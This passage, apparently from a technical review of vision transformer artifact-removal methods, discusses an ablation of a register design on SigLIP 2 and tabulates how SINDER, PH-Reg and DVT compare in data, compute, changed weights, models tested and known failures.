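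Qiu and colleagues also tested their design without the parts that PH-Reg lacks. On SigLIP 2, this lowered the ADE20k score from 49.8 to 45.0, slightly below the original model's 45.6. They conclude that registers need explicit supervision on what to absorb. However, the reduced version also lacks PH-Reg's averaged targets, so it isn't the same method. Running PH-Reg itself on SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP-8B would be a fairer comparison.

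The three earlier methods compare as follows:

| | SINDER | PH-Reg | DVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30,000 ImageNet images | Unlabeled images, ten views each | 10,000 VOC images, 768 crops each |
| Computation | About six hours on one V100 | 100 epochs on four GPUs | 100–160 seconds per image, then about two hours on eight GPUs |
| Weights changed | Singular values, ten layers at a time | New registers, position and patch embeddings, last block | None, but adds a block with 8% of the Base model's parameters |
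| Families tested | DINOv2 (giant only) | CLIP, OpenCLIP, DFN-CLIP, DINOv2 (Base) | DINO, DINOv2 with and without registers, DeiT-III, CLIP-type models |
| Known failures | Slightly worse depth with a DPT decoder; features collapse if too many weights can change | Behind DVT on DINOv2 segmentation | Worse segmentation in OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP; object detection needs position information added back; cleans only the final output |
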